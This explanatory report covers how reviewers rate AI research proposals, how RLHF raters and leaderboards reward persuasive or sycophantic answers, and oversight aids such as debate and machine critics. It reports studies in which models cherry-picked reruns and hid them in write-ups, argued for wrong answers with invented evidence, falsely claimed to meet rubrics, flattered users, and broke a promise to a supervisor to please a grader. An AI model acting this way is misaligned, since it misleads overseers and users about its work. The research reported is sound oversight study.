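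To remove differences in presentation, the researchers used the same template for every proposal and had a language model rewrite them all in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time. But the AI proposals were about 30% longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

The 79 reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and scored the proposals from 1 to 10. They gave the AI's top choices an average of 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.9. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. Feasibility was only weakly correlated with the reviewers' overall scores (0.10, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement).

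The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Most of them came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. A grant applicant would usually submit something better.

### What happened to the scores

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues asked researchers which topics they preferred, then randomly gave each of them an AI or a human idea on one of those topics without telling them which kind it was. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Forty-three people completed projects, 24 on AI ideas and 19 on human ones, spending an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, read the papers and the code.

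| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 1.35 |

Before the experiments, the "effectiveness" score measured how well reviewers expected the method to work, and afterwards it measured how well the method had worked compared with existing ones. On average, reviewers' expectations were about right for the human ideas but almost two points too high for the AI ideas.

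The extra fall for AI ideas is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is not significant on any of them when each project counts once. Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas, which makes the comparison more precise. But this only works if ideas that score well early also tend to score well later, because

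variance of the change = early variance + late variance − 2 × covariance

and the early and late scores turned out to be almost unrelated. With a covariance near zero, subtracting the early score adds noise. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.5 points for the final gap in effectiveness and slightly more for the extra fall.

The extra fall is easier to detect simply because it is larger. It combines the AI ideas' early lead with the human ideas' later one:

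(6.003 − 4.833) + (4.782 − 4.125) = 1.170 + 0.657 = 1.827

That is more than three standard errors, while the final gap of 0.657 is only about 1.3, below the usual threshold of about 2. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas did not keep their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap in effectiveness runs from the AI ideas being about 0.4 points better to 1.7 points worse. The researchers would need about 200 projects, or about 20,000 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.657.

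In a version of the test that counted each of the 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. Counting reviews separately overstates the evidence, because the four or five people reviewing the same project are all reacting to the same results.

### Could the early scores pick out the good ideas?

Early scores were also poor predictors of late scores within each group. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For the overall score, it was −0.09 and 0.16. AI ideas that early reviewers found more exciting tended to excite later reviewers less (a correlation of −0.32), though with 24 ideas this could be chance.

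Disagreement among the early reviewers may explain much of this. In the first study, Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked these rankings against the other half's scores. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66.0% in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, the reliability of one reviewer's overall score was only about 0.1, compared with about 0.3 at NeurIPS. Averaging the scores of the two or three reviewers per proposal would raise it to about 0.2.

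If the later reviewers were as reliable as those at NeurIPS, their average scores would have a reliability of about 0.64. The two panels' scores would then have a correlation of only √(0.2 × 0.64), or 0.36, even if both panels were trying to judge the same merit. A correlation that low is hard to tell from zero with about 20 ideas in each group. The proposals may therefore have contained more information about the outcome than two or three readers could extract, and a larger panel might have ranked them better.

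A larger panel would not have corrected the early preference for AI ideas. Reviewers' individual quirks mostly cancel out over dozens of reviews, and the AI ideas still scored higher, so the reviewers seem to have shared an error.

### Faults that appeared only afterwards

The early reviewers often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias could make a solid paper, but that this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Later reviewers could see the results, and one gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

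Si and colleagues sorted the comments by subject and found that the later reviewers raised more kinds of problem. They complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success, heavy computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere. Some of these faults were already visible in the proposals, but seeing real results seems to have prompted reviewers to ask about them.

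People found other faults only when they tried to carry out the plans. One AI proposal called for a nonexistent dataset of ethical dilemmas. Another relied on two text collections that lacked the social information its experiments needed. These faults resemble the invented references at ICLR, but a reviewer can notice them only by knowing the data or looking for it.

AI proposals also included work that was too expensive to carry out. Six of the 24 called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead. None of the human ideas needed this change. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had called the analysis with native speakers a potential "major contribution", and a reviewer of the finished project complained that it was missing. A model can easily add such a plan to a proposal, and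 in this case it helped win over a reviewer.

### Other explanations for the fall

These cancelled human evaluations do not explain the result. When Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, the extra fall in effectiveness was 1.87 points, slightly more than before. A stricter standard for finished papers does not explain it either, because it should have lowered the human ideas' scores by a similar amount.

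Regression to the mean explains more. If a group's early scores are high partly by luck, its later scores will tend to fall. The AI ideas in the follow-up had by chance scored better than usual, although nobody chose the 43 ideas for their high scores. Their early average for effectiveness was 6.00, while the two full sets of AI ideas averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The human ideas had by chance scored slightly worse than usual, averaging 4.83 compared with 5.10 for the full set.

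Replacing the early scores with the full-set averages, using the midpoint of the two AI sets, shrinks the extra fall in effectiveness from 1.83 to about 1.1 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The extra fall shrinks from 1.84 to about 1.3 for excitement and from 1.35 to about 0.9 for the overall score, but hardly changes for novelty. Luck could therefore account for a quarter to two-fifths of the effect on three of the four measures, though the remaining fall is still substantial.

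People may also have put less work into the AI ideas, spending an average of 94 hours on each, compared with 113 for the human ideas. But reviewers found the two groups of papers about equally faithful to the original plans (6.4 and 6.5 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. The AI projects did get lower marks for soundness (4.7 compared with 5.4). The soundness score partly reflected how well a project was executed, so weaker execution could have contributed a little. People may also have spent less time on the AI ideas because the ideas were weaker, since a method that clearly fails leaves less to analyse.

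The fall in novelty is the strangest of the four, because an experiment can show that a method doesn't work but can't make it less new. The early reviewers may have mistaken unfamiliar names for new ideas, while the later ones could see the resemblance to older methods in the finished paper. Or disappointing results may have lowered the later reviewers' opinion of everything about a project. Changes in novelty and overall scores had a correlation of 0.81, which would fit either explanation. If poor results did affect the other scores, effectiveness is the most trustworthy measure, because reviewers could compare the method's results directly with those of existing methods.

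The final scores are still opinions, but they rest on evidence that the early panel did not have. It is unclear how far the findings apply to other fields, because prompting projects are small and quick, while a clinical trial proposal gives reviewers much more to check, such as earlier trials and the applicants' experience.

In a newer study, a judge who saw only the text also had trouble telling tested ideas from untested ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and giving the judge retrieved literature did not prevent this. One possible reason is that experiments force compromises that look unattractive on paper.

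### Newer models, and reviewers who knew the question

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so the Stanford results are weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. Newer models can also run the experiments themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The model worked on each question as an agent for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and additional computing for experiments. The submissions' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the model's papers.

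Both authors rejected the agent's work, and the two papers got a 2 and a 1 on the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ones. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One task was to design a detector for changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. After several failed attempts, the agent argued that the model's internal workings contained no usable signal, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

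AI reviewers also found many of the faults. The agent could have another copy of the model review its drafts, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats rather than changing its approach. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports. The experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer would have recognised a good paper, because both papers were bad.

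It also doesn't show that knowing the question helped the authors recognize the flaws in a persuasive paper, because neither paper was persuasive. The prose was so dense that the researchers had to ask for a clearer rewrite, and both papers broke the page limit. An ordinary panel would probably have rejected them too, but nobody tested this. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and were among the researchers running the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and the small number of papers. They repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

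### Write-ups that left out the important part

The agent in that study reported its negative results honestly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the opposite in an experiment where it could compare models' claims with a known answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model. People had recently published such a method, but neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

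GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reported inflated results because they had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true average. Claude Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns.

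The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or closely followed existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked every statement could still be misled, so the problem is harder to catch than an invented reference. The researchers found it by reading the models' records of their work and comparing the scores with a baseline they knew.

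Newer models did better, but probably because they had already learned about the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it. A reader who did not know the published paper might have credited the model with a new idea.

Epoch AI has also graded models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on these tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models also tended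 to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a reviewer.

These graders had an advantage over most panels because they do the same work and know what a good result looks like. But they knew they were grading AI output, and some of the faults they found may only be departures from house style. Still, they judged the work by whether they could have used it, and good prose alone is less likely to pass that test.

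### What it costs to check

Funders will always read more proposals than they test by carrying them out, because reading takes far less time and money. In the first Stanford study, reviewers spent little more than an hour in total on each proposal. Carrying one out took about 103 hours and cost around $2,700 in pay, plus computing and another round of reviews. Funders could not test proposals for five-year projects this way.

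A funder could still test part of a plan before deciding on the full grant. It could give many applicants a small amount of money to try the riskiest step, such as showing that the data exist or that the method beats a simple alternative. A plan that sounds good but doesn't work might then fail early. This would suit fields where a first test takes weeks, but would be much less useful where it takes years.

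AI agents could make such tests cheaper. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the necessary engineering, and each used less than half of its $3,000 budget, not counting the computing for experiments. But applicants would have an incentive to report only their best run, so the funder would need to see all the runs and the code, or have someone else repeat the test.

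## Human raters in model training: do models learn to persuade instead of being right?

Epoch AI's researchers caught the models' inflated write-ups because they knew what a good result looked like. The people whose ratings train language models often have only an answer and a few minutes to judge it. Their position is much like a review panel's, except that training can adjust the model thousands of times to raise the scores they give.

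### How ratings become training

RLHF starts with a model that can already write a passable answer, usually because its developers have trained it to imitate good ones. Training then has three steps:

1. People judge a sample of the model's answers, for example by choosing the better of two.
2. The developers train a reward model to predict those judgments.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many times.

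Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to score every attempt. One training run described below involved 30,000 scored attempts.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it, training maximises

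average score − (1/β) × distance from the original model

where β sets how hard training pushes. A larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of a high score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a rater thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly raises only the reward model's score. Raters' approval should also rise if the reward model scores answers much as they would, but correctness will rise only if the scores reflect correctness.

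### The best of 16 answers

Developers can also use scores without retraining the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. This makes it easy to calculate how much an imperfect judge helps.

If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner's expected advantage in quality is that figure multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and quality. In the earlier panel model, the correlation was 0.63 when all submissions were equally well presented, which gives an advantage of 1.12 standard deviations. It was 0.50 when weak submissions had the best presentation, which gives 0.88.

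Even the worse judge is much better than picking an answer at random. Random errors favor good and bad answers equally often, so any difference in quality the judge can detect still makes the judge more likely to choose the better answer.

The last column of the table adds the assumption that one answer in 1,000 always gets the top score through a trick but is two standard deviations worse than average.

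| Answers to choose from | Quality gain, correlation 0.50 | Quality gain, correlation 0.63 | Correlation 0.63, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.05 | −0.51 |

A batch of 16 answers contains the trick less than 2% of the time, and the trick does little harm, but a batch of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time, and the answer the judge picks is on average worse than one chosen at random. A developer who tested the judge on small batches would probably miss the problem.

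Selection can also backfire without a rare trick if worse answers tend to sound better. Choosing from more answers then makes the result worse.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general rule about *sycophancy*, agreement with a user's false belief. Best-of-N selection makes a flaw more common if flawed answers rank higher on average, counting the top ranks most heavily. For example, suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic and the judge scores them one standard deviation higher. If the judge picks the top-scoring answer out of 16, it will pick a sycophantic one about a third of the time. They prove a similar rule for RLHF, and in their experiments the reward models often favoured agreeing with the user over correcting them.

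### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers had the correct answers to the reading questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

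The reading task had 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the programming task had 10 students with Python experience. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They could consult the story or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers and how often their judgments were wrong overall.

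| Task | Wrong answers approved: before | Wrong answers approved: after | All judgments that were wrong: before | All judgments that were wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. The relative increases are about 60%. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two options ended up less accurate than chance.

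The raters tried at least as hard when judging work written after RLHF. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. But the stories in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 3,700 words. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read that much, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

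Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, instead of using a reward model trained on ratings. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test that a rater wrote. The code was also harder to read, which made raters depend more on their tests.

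When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Questions about a story the model had not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that mistakes in the training setup may have produced much of this effect. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then went through the original code.

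Chandna and colleagues found two serious problems in the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story, so it could reward only what sounded right. The code also cut each story to fit a 482-token limit before giving it to the model being trained. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer, so the model could do little but guess and argue for its guess without enough evidence.

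Chandna and colleagues corrected the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

To see which fix mattered, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the story. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original experiment, so the missing story alone does not explain that small decline.

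The original authors reply that the setup was deliberate and reasonably realistic. They say that popular training software often shortens texts and that developers without the largest computing budgets still face this limit. They kept the story from the reward model to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long document. They stand by their description of the deception as unintended but accept that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these features.

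The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, since no rater could read the whole story in three minutes, though a rater could look up a quotation and the reward model could not. The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify keeping the whole story from the answering model, and most developers would want to fix that if they noticed it.

Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the repaired models. Wen's figures still hold for those raters, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and it may also have learned to make those errors more persuasive. If raters approved 70% of them, as they did in the original study, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and approved. That is slightly below the roughly 22% for the original model before RLHF, even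 though each error would be more likely to fool raters.

The programming result is probably more reliable. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to follow. Most problems were intact, though, and even the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Still, the result comes from only ten raters and a reward that the researchers designed themselves.

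### Confidence, length and good cheer

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides simpler evidence that raters' judgments depend on tone. The researchers told several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

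| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unaltered | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they checked only about 60 answers per tone, so their percentages could be off by about ten points. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2.2% versus 24.6%.

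The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. They also let their general impression of an answer affect specific judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it. Similarly, the orthopaedic reviewers rated identical methods more highly when the result was positive.

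Assertiveness correlated with separate raters' overall quality scores (0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour it. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar scores, but the models differed in too many other ways to be sure that RLHF was the reason.

Public leaderboards show the same weakness on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In August 2024 its organisers started to separate style from substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

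log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style

The style measures were length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With style taken into account, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

The organisers later began correcting for emojis and tone also. Arena, as the site is now called, reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Correcting for tone lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' complaint that Meta had not made clear enough that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It was an optimized submission in the sense used for grant proposals, although we can't tell from the votes alone how much of its appeal was style.

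These corrections can also penalise quality. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and a formula that treats length as mere style would lower its score. Arena's organisers acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they returned to uncorrected scores in August 2025 for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

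Automated judges have a related weakness. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), researchers trained a model against a rubric, a list of points that each answer had to cover. As training went on, the model claimed more and more often to have met the rubric when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. The researchers then told the judge to ignore such claims and quote the passage that met each requirement, which lowered the scores. A grant reviewer could use the same check on a proposal that has a heading for every criterion.

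### An update that users liked

A failure at OpenAI shows that ratings can mislead developers outside laboratory studies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, reinforced their negative emotions and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

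The same preference then affected the decision to release the model. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

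Compared with Wen's experiment, this is better evidence that optimizing for approval can go wrong in a real product. But it involved users' reactions, while much of RLHF relies on paid raters who follow instructions. A user who enjoys being flattered may click thumbs-up without being wrong about the facts. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

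### Models that side with their grader

A model can score well with a judge by picking up habits that the judge rewards, such as a confident tone, or by working out what the judge wants and aiming for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for the second behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run.

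They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then got a task it could finish only with a restricted tool that it had promised a supervisor not to use.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader wants the task finished | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | Difference |
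|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage of training, the model's honesty depended mostly on its prediction of what the grader would reward. In a harmless version of the test, about coding habits such as which quotation marks to use, the trend was similar, and the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed much less.

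The models came from a run without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader was automated, and the experiment did not test whether the models could fool anyone. But the experiment does show that training can make a model give more weight to its judge's opinion. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could do well in safety tests because it has recognised what they reward. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading it.

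### How raters differ from panels

| | Review panel | Raters in model training |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Researchers in the same or a neighbouring field | Anyone from chatbot users to paid specialists |
| Time per text | Often half an hour to two hours | Often one to ten minutes |
| Stakes for the judge | Reputation among colleagues | A small payment, or nothing |
| What judges learn about their errors | Little, and usually years later | Can be immediate if the answer is known |
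| What the writer learns | One set of scores and comments per round | A score for every attempt |
| Optimization | Indirect: applicants guess what reviewers like | Direct: each score changes the model |

Panels have more expertise and time than the raters, and they face much weaker optimization. An applicant may revise a proposal a few dozen times but learns its real score only once. The raters' results are therefore a warning about what stronger optimization could do to panels, but they can't be used to estimate how much it has already affected them.

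Developers can check their judges much more easily than funders. They can mix in questions with known answers, count how many wrong answers the raters approve, and replace a bad reward. They can also withdraw a bad model within days, while a funder may be committed to a bad project for five years. But checking raters this way works only on questions somebody can already answer. When developers want a model to do original research, their raters, like a grant panel, have to judge work without a known answer to compare it with.

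Applicants can also borrow the developers' methods, for example by having a language model write 16 versions of one proposal and another model choose the best. In training, the candidate answers differ in correctness, so selection partly favours correct ones. The 16 proposals all describe the same research, so selection can improve only the presentation.

The earlier panel model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the versions vary in presentation as much as different applicants' proposals do, and the judging model scores them by the panel's standards and with the same amount of noise, the winning version will be about 0.67 standard deviations better presented than the average one. That would raise its panel score by about 0.2 standard deviations, as much as six hours of professional editing did in Feld's experiment.

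## Aids for judges: debate, machine criticism and formal proof

A reviewer who sees only a polished text, with no argument against it, can easily be misled by the polish. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. Most of them change what the judge sees, for example by adding an opponent's argument or a list of faults.

### Two advisers who disagree

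Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The method rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is a pessimistic stand-in for ordinary RLHF, so it is fairly easy for debate to outperform.

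*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of debate. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
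|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, partly with best-of-N selection. AI judges then became more accurate when they read debates but less accurate when they had a single adviser. A grant application is more like the single adviser, because it presents only the applicant's case.

The result depended on the quotation tool, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story and the judge could not have found out. A grant proposal gives debaters less to quote, since much of it describes work that has not happened yet.

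In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. On the reading tasks, judges did best when given the text itself. In these early experiments, then, debate helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked.

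### Newer results with human judges

Two later experiments tested people who might start with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half held a mistaken general belief.

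| Experiment | Debate: before | Debate: after | One adviser: before | One adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who first answered correctly abandoned that answer about half the time when a single adviser argued against it.

The larger gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so these judges may have done no better than chance. Some of the rise could also be regression to the mean, because the group started below 50%. A second group that read debates rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, which regression to the mean does not explain, but that rise was not significant after correction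 for multiple tests.

Discussion did not improve the judges' accuracy. The second group talked the question over after reading the debate, and its accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining independent votes instead, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The lack of improvement from discussion fits the results from the mock NIH panels, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

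When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer gave it up 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A funder that wants several AI opinions should therefore probably ask different models.

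None of these experiments used experts judging work in their own field. An expert reviewer knows more than these participants did and may gain less from a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found, in experiments on code and logic, that debate helped a judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, which would make the method more practical for a funder with thousands of proposals.

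A critic can also help keep a model from learning to fool its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker AI model judged a stronger one's answers to mathematics problems, and its verdicts served as the reward. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic that argued against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%.

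The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also removed some useful detail. An opponent's argument is also written to persuade, and a judge who can't check it may simply believe the opponent instead.

### A model that looks for faults

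A machine critic lists possible faults and leaves the verdict to the reviewer, unlike the AI reviewers that issue scores. The standard early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained it with RLHF, which could have taught it to write critiques that merely sound good. To reduce this risk, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and document them. Raters comparing critiques of this code therefore knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

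CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more false alarms. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They seldom added comments of their own, so they mostly removed CriticGPT's errors rather than finding bugs it had missed.

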